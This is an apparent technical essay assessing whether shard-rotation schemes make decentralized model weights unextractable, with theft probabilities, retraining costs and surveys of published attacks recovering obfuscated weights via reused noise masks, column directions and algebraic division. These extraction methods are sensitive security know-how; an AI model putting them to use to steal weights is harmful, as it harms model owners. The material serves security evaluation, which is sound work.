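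### The odds of collecting a matching set

Long and colleagues calculate a thief's chances from the share p of all nodes that the thief controls, the number R of replicas per stage and the number S of stages. They assume that the network fills every place at random at each transform. The thief's chance of holding at least one replica of a given stage at one step is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ.

Without transforms, the thief can collect the stages over all T steps, and the chance of getting every one is

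[1 − (1 − p)ᴿᵀ]ˢ

With transforms and skip connections, all stages have to come from within three consecutive steps, because the thief can use the known transforms to convert the first and last of the three to the middle one. The chance for one such window is

[1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ]ˢ

and there are T − 2 windows. The table applies the formulas to the thief from the start of the section, with p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 32. The middle row is for a network with transforms but no skip connections, where only neighbouring pairs of stages have to match.

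| | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No transforms | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Transforms, no skip connections | about 1 in 20 million | 99.5% |
| Transforms and skip connections | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

With a transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 steps take three and a half days. Transforms alone would only delay the thief by that long, but the skip connections reduce the thief's odds of success to practically zero.

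A larger thief in a network with more replicas has a much better chance of success. With p = 0.01 and R = 100, both at the upper end of the ranges that Long and colleagues consider, the thief has a 95% chance of holding some replica of a given stage within a three-step window. The chance of holding all 32 stages is 0.95³², or about 20% per window. If the windows were independent, the thief would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 20 of them, which takes about 11 minutes. Long and colleagues state that their method needs R to stay small and 3pR to be below about 0.2, but 3pR is 3 in this example.

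That calculation overstates the thief's chances, because nodes normally keep their stage and new nodes have to wait. If no nodes move, the same thief has only about a one in two million chance of covering all 32 stages at any one time. The security of a network with many replicas therefore depends mainly on how quickly someone can move nodes between stages, which the formulas leave out.

The formulas also favour the defender by assuming that the thief knows only the transforms from the steps at which they copied a shard. But a node that stays on one stage receives every transform for both of its boundaries, and if it keeps them, it can convert an old copy of its stage into any later version. That undoes much of what the skip connections achieve, so the odds for a thief with long-lived nodes may be closer to the middle row of the table than to the last. Long and colleagues don't calculate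 this case.

Transforms offer no protection against someone who holds every stage at once, because shards from the same moment fit together. In a network with seven stages, like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, a person with 20 randomly placed nodes would have about a 70% chance of having at least one on every stage. Long and colleagues assume that no attacker has nearly enough computers for this, and they suggest confining each participant to a single stage. That works only if the network can tell which nodes belong to the same person.

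### Old secret shares are worthless, old shards are not

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how holders of secret shares can replace them at regular intervals without changing the secret. This limits the time a thief has to collect enough shares. If a secret has to last five years and the holders renew their shares every week, the thief has one week instead of five years.

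The earlier example shared the number 42 with the polynomial 42 + 17x + 58x², modulo 97, so that any three of five holders could recover it. To renew the shares, the holders add a random polynomial that equals 0 at x = 0, such as 31x + 6x². The new polynomial is 42 + 48x + 64x², which still equals 42 at x = 0.

| Holder | Old share | Added number | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 37 | 57 |
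| 2 | 17 | 86 | 6 |
| 3 | 33 | 50 | 83 |
| 4 | 68 | 26 | 94 |
| 5 | 25 | 14 | 39 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can apply the same shortcut as before to their new shares and get 3·57 − 3·6 + 83 = 236, which wraps to 42. A thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 gets 3·20 − 3·17 + 83 = 92, which is wrong.

The thief can't repair this result either, because the new coefficients, 48 and 64, are uniformly random and independent of the old 17 and 58. The two sets of shares are therefore like two separate sharings of the same number, and all 97 possible secrets are still equally likely to someone with two old and two new shares. Herzberg and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of renewals, as long as the thief never has enough shares from a single period to recover the secret.

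No dealer has to know the added polynomial. Each holder makes up a polynomial, sends every other holder its value at that holder's number, and adds up the values they receive. One honest holder's random numbers are enough to make the total random. The holders then delete the old shares. The proof also assumes that nobody can intercept the values on the way. If the holders encrypt them, the security is computational. Protection against holders who send false values needs further assumptions, and fewer than half of the holders may be corrupt in any period.

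Long and colleagues' method follows the same schedule as this scheme but does not provide its guarantee. A single old secret share is only a random number to a thief, whereas a stolen old layer shard still computes the same function as before, provided that its input is in the old coordinates.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

The row (2, 1) in V became (0.4, 2.2) and then (−2.2, 0.4). All three have the same length, since the squares of their entries add up to 5. The angle between the two rows of V also stays the same, because a rotation turns both rows by the same angle.

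A matrix generally stretches lists by different amounts in different directions. The amounts are its singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors, with one set for input lists and another for output lists. In every row of the example, V has the singular values 3.26 and 1.84 and the same input directions. The rotation changes only V's output directions. It acts on U from the other side, so U keeps its output directions instead.

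The rotation hides the remaining directions very well. A rotation can be chosen uniformly at random because a full turn leads back to the start, whereas a real number can't. Long and colleagues draw their matrices so that every orthogonal matrix is equally likely. Every original orientation is therefore equally plausible to someone who sees only one rotated table. Long and colleagues also found that the transforms typically moved random tables about as far from their starting values as two unrelated tables of the same size are from each other, with a similarity close to zero.

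But several tables in a layer share each transform. The same rotation applies to all three tables that prepare a list for attention, so the relations between them also survive. A perfect scheme would need at least one random number for every weight, but a rotation has only about two million for a layer of about 61 million weights. It hides only the layer's orientation. Other researchers have broken some weight disguises of this general type, as the next section describes.

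### How much accuracy and time the transforms cost

Computers round the result of each multiplication, so thousands of transforms could gradually damage a network. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of them to two public language models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01 and the predicted probabilities hardly changed. With 16-bit formats, the errors grew until the models were unusable.

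To prevent this, each node can keep a more precise copy of its weights on disk, apply the transforms to that copy, and load a rounded version onto the graphics card. With this change, the errors stayed negligible in every format.

The error also depends on the type of transform. If a matrix stretches some directions more than others, the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of transforms. A rotation doesn't stretch any direction, so the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the number of transforms. For 10,000 rotations, Long and colleagues estimate a relative error of at most about one in a million with the precise copy. By the same formula, the limit would be about one in ten thousand after a year of rotations at one every 30 seconds, or about a million rotations.

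| Use | How often | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Llama 3.2 1B | every 30 seconds | about 3% | about 10% |
| Training GPT-2 | every 100 steps | 1.6% | under 1% |

The transforms add about 0.1% to the traffic when the model is running. Sending one transform takes half as many numbers as sending one batch of activations. The 3% figure is harder to reconstruct, because one transform takes about 0.05 seconds on an A100 graphics card, mostly to generate the random matrix, and that is only 0.2% of a 30-second interval. The 3% presumably covers more than one transform per interval.

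All these measurements come from simulations on single machines. Over the internet, the delays would depend on the connections and on how quickly all the replicas on both sides of a boundary can switch together. Even if the real overhead were ten times as high, it would be tiny compared with that of MPC.

### Not every training method can follow a rotation

When a node rotates its weights during training, it must also rotate everything the optimiser stores about past gradients. This is easy if the optimiser keeps only an average of the gradients, because the node can apply the same rotation to that average.

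Adam and its variant AdamW, two widely used optimisers, also keep an average of the squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs. Suppose the optimiser has stored the squares 9 and 16. If the gradient was (3, 4), the matrix T₁ turns it into (−1.4, 4.8), with squares of about 2 and 23. If it was (3, −4), the same matrix turns it into (5, 0), with squares of 25 and 0. The node can't tell which pair is right from the stored squares alone.

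Long and colleagues therefore used Muon, an optimiser that stores only the average. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, the smallest with 124 million weights, on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. They applied a transform every half a million tokens, for a total of about 3,800 transforms. The table shows the final loss on text not used in training, where lower is better.

| Model | No transforms | Rotations | Transforms that also stretch by up to about 10% |
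|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.74 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.16 | 3.17 | 4.48 |

Rotations did not visibly harm training, as the theory predicts for Muon. Stretching transforms would scramble a shard more thoroughly, because they also change its singular values. But training matched the baseline only when the transforms stretched by up to about 1%, and 10% was already too much.

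### Retraining a mismatched model

A thief who can't find the bridges could train the mismatched model until its pieces fit again. To measure how much this saves, Long and colleagues define the excludability ratio. If M is the model that the participants trained and M′ is the thief's copy, the ratio is

compute to obtain M′ / compute to train M from scratch

The copy has to be about as good as the original, for example within 0.5 points of perplexity. The compute counted for it includes what the thief spent taking part in the network. Someone who trains a new model from scratch has a ratio of 1, and a thief who copies a finished model has a ratio of about 0. With plain shards, a thief who patiently collected them would also have a ratio close to 0.

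Long and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one with Meta's published weights and one with weights they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They treated every layer as a separate stage, transformed the boundaries between layers, and assembled the model from layers taken at different times. The mismatched model started with a perplexity of more than 60,000, about the same as a network with random weights. They then trained it on FineWeb and compared the compute this took with that of training from scratch.

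The mismatched model needed at least 60% of the compute of training from scratch to reach a perplexity of 20, and about 80% to reach 17. Meta's original has a perplexity of about 19. Stretching transforms slightly raised the compute needed to reach 20, and raised the compute needed to reach 17 to as much as training from scratch.

So the thief saves less as the target gets harder, and 20 to 40% is a modest saving for someone who has collected every layer. But the test probably made recovery harder than it would be after a real theft, because every boundary between layers was inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so it had 15 mismatched boundaries. A seven-stage pipeline would have only six, and the layers within each stage would still fit together.

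The number of mismatched boundaries seems to matter. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) was close to the one for improving a finished model when only a few boundaries were mismatched, but close to the one for training from scratch when many were. They report the compute only for the case with many mismatched boundaries.

Long and colleagues' thief also retrained all the weights. To save computation, a thief might keep the layers fixed and train only the bridges, which have about 31 million free parameters for 15 boundaries, compared with more than a billion weights. Long and colleagues report no test of this.

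They consider a ratio above 0.1 enough in practice, because a tenth of the compute needed to train a very large model is still beyond most individuals and groups. Whether it is enough depends on who wants the model. If the model cost $100 million to train, a ratio of 0.1 would let a rival company have it for $10 million.

### Activations from the same text

Activations could reveal the bridge matrix with much less computation. If the same text passes through the network at two times and the weights have otherwise stayed the same, the activations at a boundary differ only by the bridge matrix. Someone with enough matching activations from both times could calculate it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

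They argue that the situation would hardly ever arise by chance, because the network draws texts at random from a huge collection and sends them to random replicas. During training, the weights also change between the two times. A dishonest node could try to force a match by sending false activations. To defend against this, the network would compare each node's activations with its earlier ones and with those of other replicas, and expel nodes that stand out.

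The paper proposes this defence but reports no experiment with it. Since each transform changes the activations, a comparison over time would have to rely on features that the transforms preserve, such as the length of each list.

The argument also depends on who handles the texts. In the design that Avraham and colleagues describe for the Pluralis-8B run, separate computers called trainers pick the texts and carry the activations across every boundary between stages. A trainer holds no weights, but it has access to much more of the traffic than a node on one stage does, so the network would have to trust its trainers or watch them too. In the September 2026 test, Pluralis Research replaced the central trainers with direct exchange between nodes.

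### From a simulation to a public network

Avraham and colleagues write that the transforms ensure the weights "can never be extracted from a node at all". Long and colleagues' experiments don't support such a strong claim. The Pluralis-8B run used AdamW, so it can't have tested the claim in the form that Long and colleagues studied.

The way nodes joined that run would also need to change. Contributors downloaded a stored copy of their stage that was already out of date. For the next 400 training steps, they received the other replicas' averaged weights without contributing their own. If the stage had rotated in the meantime, the old copy would be in the wrong coordinates, and averaging it with the current weights would mix two unrelated versions. The network would have to store a new copy after every transform or give newcomers the missing transforms, which the method is meant to withhold.

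The hundredfold compression of the traffic between stages may cause a further problem. If most of the compression comes from sending fewer numbers per token, a stage with a width of 2,048 might send only about 20. A rotation of 20 numbers has 190 free parameters, compared with about two million for a rotation of the full width. It is an open question whether the method can rotate the full width while the nodes send so little.

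Long and colleagues also point out a drawback for society. If nobody can get the complete weights, nobody can inspect them for hidden problems or shut the model down by taking them away. They suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behavior.

Only Pluralis Research appears to have published a test of the method. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and did not study attacks that observe a computer from outside, for example by timing its calculations.

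## How have similar disguises of model weights held up under attack?

The tests on partly exposed models showed that hiding a few layers of a private model in the protected area of a customer's processor (the protected chip) often fails to stop theft. Designers therefore began putting every layer on the ordinary graphics chip in scrambled form and keeping only the key on the protected chip. Unlike the changing shards, these disguises have been through several rounds of attacks by outsiders.

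### Four cheap disguises

The graphics chip multiplies the activations by the scrambled weights, and the protected chip then corrects the result. If the designers hid every weight under its own random number, the protected chip would have to multiply the activations by all those numbers to correct the result, which is as much work as running the layer itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes avoid this work with one or more of four disguises.

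The table shows what each disguise does to a column with the weights 1, 2 and 2. The last column gives the number of random choices for a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a size used in BERT-Base.

| Disguise | Effect on the table | Example column becomes | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Puts the columns in a secret order | 1, 2, 2 in another position | 768 positions |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret factor | 3, 6, 6 | 768 factors |
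| Sparse mask | Changes a few entries | 1, 9, 2 | up to about 5,900 entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds multiples of a few random columns to every column | 11, 0, 8 | about 3,100 numbers |

In the last row, the random column is 5, −1, 3, and the disguise adds it twice. Perfect secrecy would take 589,824 random numbers, and the disguises use at most about 1% of that many. The scrambled table must therefore reveal something about the weights unless they are almost entirely predictable.

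### What the designers claimed

TransLinkGuard disguises a layer's weights by storing them in a secret order. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations (5, 7, 2) by the weights 2, 10 and 1 and adds the products to get 82. If the weights are stored as 1, 2, 10, activations in the matching order, (2, 5, 7), still give 82, but the original order gives 39. Each layer has its own order, and a protected chip rearranges the activations between layers. A customer who watched this step could work out the order, so the chip first adds random numbers to the activations and has the graphics chip do a multiplication on the sum. The protected chip then removes the effect of the random numbers and rearranges the result. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, claimed that a thief with all the scrambled weights does hardly better than one who can only send questions to the model. They also reported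 a negligible delay and no loss of accuracy.

SLIP, a method from Microsoft, splits a weight table into two tables that add up to the original. A trusted computer, such as a cloud server, keeps the part with the largest singular values, and the customer's device gets the rest. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) splits into (2, 2) and (2, 2) for the server and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the device. For the activations (1, 2), the server computes (6, 6) and the device computes (−1, 1), which add up to the correct result, (5, 7). For a large table, the server keeps only a few of the singular components, so the device does most of the computation.

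SLIP also hides the activations from the device. The server adds a random mask, say (10, 20), to the activations (1, 2), and the device works on (11, 22) and returns (−11, 11). The server then subtracts the mask's effect, (−10, 10), which it computed beforehand, and gets (−1, 1). The real system uses numbers that wrap around, so a uniformly random mask hides the activations perfectly.

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) described its method as "both practical for real-world applications and provably secure". *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) supplied the detailed proofs. They cover the messages between the server and the device, and show that a device that follows the protocol learns nothing from those messages beyond the model's input and output and its own part of the weights.

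The proofs cover the messages and assume that the device's part of the weights is useless to a thief. Jain and colleagues call a split safe if anyone who builds a good copy with the device's part could have built one about as good by querying the model alone. They describe the split by singular values as a heuristic and don't prove that it is safe. The evidence for its safety is only empirical. Refael and colleagues report that retraining the exposed part restored only some of the model's performance.

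Cryptographers study a general way to hide a program's contents while leaving it usable, but it is extremely slow and produces enormous programs. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Disguising it takes 23.5 minutes, and the disguised program fills 11.6 gigabytes and takes 77 seconds per run.

### Masks from a small stock of noise

A new mask for one layer of Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, consists of 14,336 random numbers. The protected chip takes about 70 milliseconds to compute the mask's effect, or more than two seconds per token over 32 layers. A designer can cut the time per layer to 0.23 milliseconds by storing ten random masks with their effects and mixing them in new proportions each time.

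Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this shortcut breaks the protection, because a new mixture of old random numbers hides less than new random numbers would. Suppose the only stored list is (3, 5), so every mask is some multiple c of it. The activations (x, y) become x + 3c and y + 5c. Five times the first minus three times the second is 5x − 3y for any c, so the mask never hides this combination. With ten stored lists, the masks cover only ten of the 14,336 dimensions.

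Saini and colleagues simulated a system like TransLinkGuard with stored noise and recovered the secret order of one layer of Llama-3 8B in about 6 minutes. Llama-3.1 405B, which is about 50 times as large, took 101 minutes. Their copy of the 8B model answered 82.34% of school mathematics problems correctly, the same as the original. It also ran 13 times as fast as the protected version because it no longer needed the protected chip. Storing more lists only made the attack take proportionally longer.

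This attack doesn't need a public model for comparison, but it depends on the stored noise. Saini and colleagues argue that a system like TransLinkGuard must use stored noise to be fast enough. In their tests, generating new random numbers for every mask increased the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187. The attack doesn't break this slower version. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems with a similar design but did not attack it. SLIP's proof requires a uniformly random mask, so it wouldn't cover a version that reused a small stock of noise.

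The same flaw affects two other schemes, Soter and TSQP, which mix secret test calculations with the real ones to detect whether the device falsifies results. Both build the tests from a small stored set, and in a simulation Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from the real data. A device could then do the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

### Columns that keep their direction

Zhou and colleagues examined the scrambled weights themselves. The schemes depend on a thief being unable to use a table of weights that has been reordered, scaled or masked. But moving a column or tripling its values doesn't change its direction. A sparse mask changes too few entries to turn a column far, and a low-rank mask disturbs only a few of its dimensions.

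The direction helps a thief who knows what to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task, using four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion weights. Each private model was a fine-tuned version of a public one, with only slightly different weights. The thief had the public model and less than 1% of the task data. If a scheme changed its keys, the thief also had several differently scrambled copies of the weights. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies the thief made.

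| Disguise | Copy trained directly from the scrambled weights | Copy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard (permutation) | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (permutation, scaling and low-rank mask) | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four disguises together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

A thief with undisguised weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the task data reached 62.5%. The attack therefore recovered almost everything the disguises were meant to protect, even when the designers' methods were combined. Each combination was run only once, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

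The middle column matters for the changing shards. Anyone who tried only to train the scrambled weights would have concluded that they were useless, since the public model gave better results. Long and colleagues' retraining test has this limitation, because their thief did not first try to undo the transforms. The modest saving it measured is therefore weak evidence of what an attack designed for those transforms would save.

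*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes two weaknesses that overlap with these findings. Schemes that alter only a few weights rely on a thief being unable to find them, but altered weights form visible clusters among the trained ones. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights, so a thief who finds them has nearly all of the model's original weights. Schemes that disguise all the weights rely on the result no longer resembling a public model, but simple scaling preserves the resemblance.

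Zheng and colleagues tested these weaknesses on four image-recognition networks. They measured the ratio of the thief's accuracy to that of a thief who could only query the model. The ratio was 2.60 without protection, 2.44 for a scheme that replaces the largest weights, 2.25 for Soter, and 1.95 for ShadowNet, which combines reordering, scaling and masks. These numbers may be unreliable because the preprint still contains drafting notes and rates the same scheme inconsistently.

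### What a sound scheme would need

Zhou and colleagues set three conditions for a disguise. The corrected result must be exactly right, the protected chip must do negligible work compared with the multiplication it avoids, and the disguise must resist a thief limited to a stated number of scrambled copies and amount of task data. The thief wins if any attack that runs in a practical amount of time yields a copy within five percentage points of the original's accuracy.

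The third condition is much stricter than surviving a list of known attacks, and nobody has proved that a scheme that adds little computation meets it. Their analysis shows that such a scheme has to mix columns or rows with each other, because merely moving or stretching them leaves them recognisable.

Zhou and colleagues built a disguise that does this by combining two original columns in each exposed one and mixing the rows in the same way. Running one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Under the same attack, the thief's copies were on average no better than copies made without the scrambled weights, though in one of the nine combinations the thief still did 31% better with them. They didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they claim no general security for it.

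GroupCover, a 2024 scheme, mixes groups of similar weight columns. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it limited the thief's advantage to a ratio of 1.14. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a thief with a public model could guess which columns are grouped together, but did not test this.

Zheng and colleagues report a ratio of 0.56 for their scheme, ConvShatter. No scheme can protect a model better than hiding all of it, because a thief can always ignore the scrambled weights and get a ratio of 1. A value below 1 therefore means that the attack had a poor starting point, and it is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

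Neither of the two published attacks directly breaks a permutation lock that uses new random masks and protects a model unrelated to any public one. Such a system would be slow, and its safety would still depend on nobody finding a third attack.

### From a customer's device to a training network

A node in a training network holds only one stage of the model, whereas these thieves are customers who hold every scrambled layer from the first day. The closest match to them is a thief who keeps rejoining the network to collect every stage.

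Long and colleagues' rotations also hide more than a permutation, which is a very simple orthogonal matrix. The rotations mix all the columns of a table together, so the individual column directions are lost. On a customer's device, the protected chip would have to undo this mixing for every token, which would take about as much computation as the original multiplication. In a pipeline, the next stage's weights absorb the rotation, so nobody has to undo it.

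However, changing the disguise frequently can help a thief. Zhou and colleagues found that each new key gives the thief another view of the same weights, and that comparing these views can make the weights easier to recover. Likewise, once training has ended, a thief with copies of one stage from two different days may be able to learn how the coordinates changed in between.

The attack on column directions also needs a public model closely related to the target. A network trained from scratch has no such model unless its participants publish snapshots during training.

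## What kind of claim can "unextractable" be?

TransLinkGuard and similar schemes did well in tests until other researchers found the right attack. Cryptographers try to rule out such surprises with proofs. Whether a proof could support the word "unextractable" depends on what a network can hide from a thief and how much computing power the thief may use.

### Why an unlimited computer always wins

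Information-theoretic security is impossible when nodes compute on plain layers, because everything in a shard is information about the model. Rotating the shards hides only their orientation, which is of no use to someone stealing the model.

A thief can test guesses at the bridge between two mismatched stages, although it seems better hidden. Long and colleagues point out that infinitely many bridges are consistent with the thief's copies, since for each bridge some original table would have produced them. But the thief can put a bridge between the stages and run the model on ordinary text. The right one gives sensible predictions, and nearly all the others give gibberish. An unlimited computer could try every matrix of 16-bit numbers and keep the one with the lowest loss. In Shamir's proof, two shares also fit every possible secret, but they allow no such test.

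An attacker can also use computing power to obtain shards. In Long and colleagues' design, anyone who proves they have the hardware for a stage can join and eventually receive one, so an attacker with unlimited computers could fill almost every place in the network and hold all the stages at once. In secret sharing, more computing power doesn't give an attacker more shares.

### Hiding the weights does not hide the recipe

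Even if the participants accepted the overhead of training their model with MPC, so that no group below the threshold ever saw a weight, an attacker with unlimited computing power could still train a model of the same quality using the same text and code.

The training data and method would both be public. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) presents this as an advantage over company models, because users can look for dangerous behaviour that someone might have planted. Long and colleagues also allow for open code and data, so anyone with enough computing power could train their own model, which corresponds to an excludability ratio of 1.

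The new model would have different weights but would answer questions about as well as the old one. A great many sets of weights perform equally well, and the value is in any of them, whereas Long wrote in his 2025 essay that "the value of a model is in its weight set".

Hiding a model's weights is like locking a map in a safe. The safe keeps people from seeing that particular map, but anyone may survey the coast and draw another, so the safe is worth at most the cost of a new survey. Hiding the weights also doesn't stop a thief from training a copy on the model's answers.

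A network can therefore only make an equivalent model difficult to obtain. "Unextractable" can be a computational claim, if this difficulty follows from a hard problem, or an empirical claim, if it is based on measured attacks.

### A ceiling that encryption does not have

With encryption, the defender can make the key as hard to guess as they like. A computer that tries a billion billion keys per second needs about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key. Each additional bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the user.

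The designers of a shard network have no such option. They can transform the shards more often or in more complicated ways, but if repairing stolen shards costs more than training a model, the thief will train one instead. The excludability ratio therefore can't rise above 1, however good the transforms are. A larger model raises the thief's costs only by raising the cost of training, which the participants also pay.

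The ceiling may be slightly lower than 1 if computing power means machine time. Long's 2024 paper cites a trial in which training a billion-weight model over ordinary connections had roughly 20% less throughput than central training. A thief with a datacentre could avoid that loss and train the same model in about 80% of the machine time. Keeping the data and code secret would raise the ceiling, because a rival would first have to find a training recipe that works. Secrecy would also remove the openness Long wants.

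A thief may also need fewer resources than the ceiling because a model's weights can usually be improved gradually. As *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains, a cipher's operations have high diffusion, which means that a small change spreads through the entire result. A code-breaker therefore can't tell whether a guess is getting closer. Neural networks rely on linear operations with low diffusion, so slightly better weights usually give a slightly lower loss. Training and repairing a mismatched model both work by following this slope downhill.

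### What a 60% attack proves

A successful attack that uses 60% of the compute needed for training sets an upper bound on the compute needed for extraction. The most efficient attack needs at most that much, but it may need less. A lower bound would show that every attack, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain amount.

Long and colleagues define the excludability ratio "assuming this attack is the best possible attack". If that assumption held, their measured 60% would be the actual ratio. Otherwise, 60% is only an upper bound, and the ratio for the model they tested is somewhere between 0 and about 0.6. They treat this upper bound as a lower bound when they conclude that the ratio "does not fall below 0.6".

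The search for a better attack was limited. The experiments kept the training software's standard settings and varied only the learning rate, over a 15-fold range. For the stricter target, training from scratch took 20 billion tokens, and the best repair with rotated shards took about 16 billion. It is unknown whether another optimiser, a different order of training or a direct search for the bridges would need 10 billion tokens or 100 million.

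Other researchers have seen such a gap close suddenly. TaylorMLP publishes a model in a form that people can run, but only slowly, without seeing the original weights. Its designers claimed that fine-tuning the published version was infeasible. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used school algebra instead of fine-tuning.

TaylorMLP replaces each weight with several numbers, each of which is the weight multiplied by a different function of the same hidden number. In a simplified version, the weight is 2, the hidden number x is 4, and the published numbers are 2 × 3x² = 96 and 2 × 3x = 24. Dividing 96 by 24 cancels the weight and gives x = 4. Dividing 96 by 3 × 4² = 48 then gives the weight, 2.

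The real functions are more complicated, but the same division works. Yang and colleagues tested six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and recovered at least 99.7% of the disguised weights to within 1%. The largest model took less than ten minutes and cost $0.22 on a computer without a graphics card. The rotations have no flaw this simple, but the example shows that we can infer little about the difficulty of one attack from the difficulty of another.

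Proof-of-Learning is an even closer precedent. A developer saves copies of a model during training as evidence of the work, and a checker repeats some of the steps. The designers tried several ways to forge such a record for a stolen model and found none that took less computation than training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team then proposed forgeries requiring less computation, but one of them didn't work and another succeeded only against weak settings. Fang and colleagues found forgeries that worked across settings and took a fraction of the computation. These exploited the checker's tolerance for rounding noise and the fact that it checked only the largest steps.

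### What a lower bound would need

Cryptographers usually prove a lower bound by reduction. They show that anyone who breaks the scheme could use the same method to solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Krawczyk's proof for short secret shares works this way.

Yang and colleagues say such a proof requires an exact description of the scheme, a stated hard problem, a precise definition of a successful attack, and a reduction. Long and colleagues describe their transforms exactly, and the excludability ratio is a good start on defining a successful attack. But they name no hard problem and give no reduction, and nobody else appears to have published one.

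They do write that their security relies on "standard cryptographic assumptions", and give the honesty of most participants as the main example. Many MPC proofs also assume an honest majority, but they prove that security follows from that assumption. In a seven-stage network with 330 nodes, seven dishonest nodes that each hold a different stage can be enough to extract the model, even though 98% of the nodes are honest.

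The definition also needs care, because existing ones don't fit. Yang and colleagues define weight recovery as recovering the original weights or something very close to them. A thief who copied all the stages of a rotated model at the same moment would have a perfect working copy but not the original weights, so the theft would have failed under this definition.

Their strictest definition, weight indistinguishability, has the opposite problem, because a scheme can fail it without giving the attacker a working model. The attacker sees two models trained on the same data and a disguised version of one of them, and must not be able to tell which one it is. Rotated shards fail this test. Suppose one model contains the table with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) from the earlier example, and the other has (2, 0) and (0, 3). The disguised table has rows (−2.2, 0.4) and (−1.8, −2.4). The squares of the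 entries in its two rows add up to 5 and 9, as they do in the first model, while those in the second add up to 4 and 9. The attacker can therefore identify the first model without undoing the rotation.

A suitable definition would limit the performance an attacker can reach at a given cost. For example, an attacker who spends less than a fraction r of the training cost should have at most a negligible chance of getting a model whose perplexity is within 0.5 points of the original's. The spending limit is essential, because an attacker without one can always retrain the model.

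For r = 1, the proof would have to show that a thief with stolen shards does no better than one who starts with random weights. Long's 2024 paper set this standard by requiring that extracting a usable model take more resources than training one. Long and colleagues' experiment rules this out for rotations, because a thief with mismatched shards saved up to 40%.

A smaller r, such as 0.1, might still hold, but a proof would have to show how much of the work put into training a network survives when its parts no longer fit together. Fang and colleagues faced a similar obstacle. They couldn't prove that someone with the final weights can't forge a training record with little computation without knowing whether those weights determine a single path of training steps, which is an open problem in learning theory. They didn't turn this gap into an attack, and a missing proof alone doesn't show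 that a claim is false.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a model unextractable usually combine three claims that rest on different assumptions. The first is that nobody collects all the shards in time, the second is that shards from different times don't fit together, and the third is that making them fit takes a lot of computation.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
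|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects all the shards in time | Probability calculation | The thief controls few nodes, and holders of different stages don't collude. The network places nodes at random, keeps few replicas and protects its stored snapshots. | Formulas, but no test in a public network |
| Shards from different times don't fit | Mathematics, if the nodes behave | The transforms are random, and nodes delete them. No thief stays next to a boundary long enough to record every transform between two copies. No thief sees the same text pass through unchanged weights at both times. | Simulations in which the mismatched model was as bad as a random one |
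| Making them fit is expensive | Empirical | No other repair is much cheaper than the retraining that Long and colleagues tried. Their result also holds for larger models with fewer mismatched boundaries. | Repairs of a billion-weight model that took at least 60% of the training compute |

The claims don't always back each other up. The difficulty of repair protects the model only against a thief who has every stage, but from different times and without the bridges.

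None of the three claims covers a thief who has most of the stages from the same moment and trains the missing ones. Long and colleagues mention this case and say that if the training takes a fraction α of the original compute, the excludability ratio is α, but they don't measure α. A seven-stage network could therefore satisfy every assumption in the table and still lose its model to someone who has six stages, if the seventh takes little compute to rebuild.

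Only the claim about fit has something like a proof, and that proof concerns the coordinates of the weights. Long's 2025 statement that extraction "is not possible" depends on all three claims and on an estimate of the resources needed to obtain the missing stage.

### The case for an economic promise

Supporters of the method can accept nearly all of this and still defend it. MPC would make training thousands of times slower, so nobody would train a large model that way. The practical alternatives are to give every participant the whole model or to let one company keep it. A scheme that forces a thief to redo even a tenth of the training is a large improvement over giving everyone the model.

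The ceiling of 1 also applies to a company that keeps its weights in a guarded datacentre, because it can't stop a rival from training an equally good model. Participants in a shared network with a ratio close to 1 would have about as much protection against copying as the company does. They need to earn back their costs, and for that it is enough to make copying unprofitable, which is also how locks, banknotes and safes deter theft and forgery.

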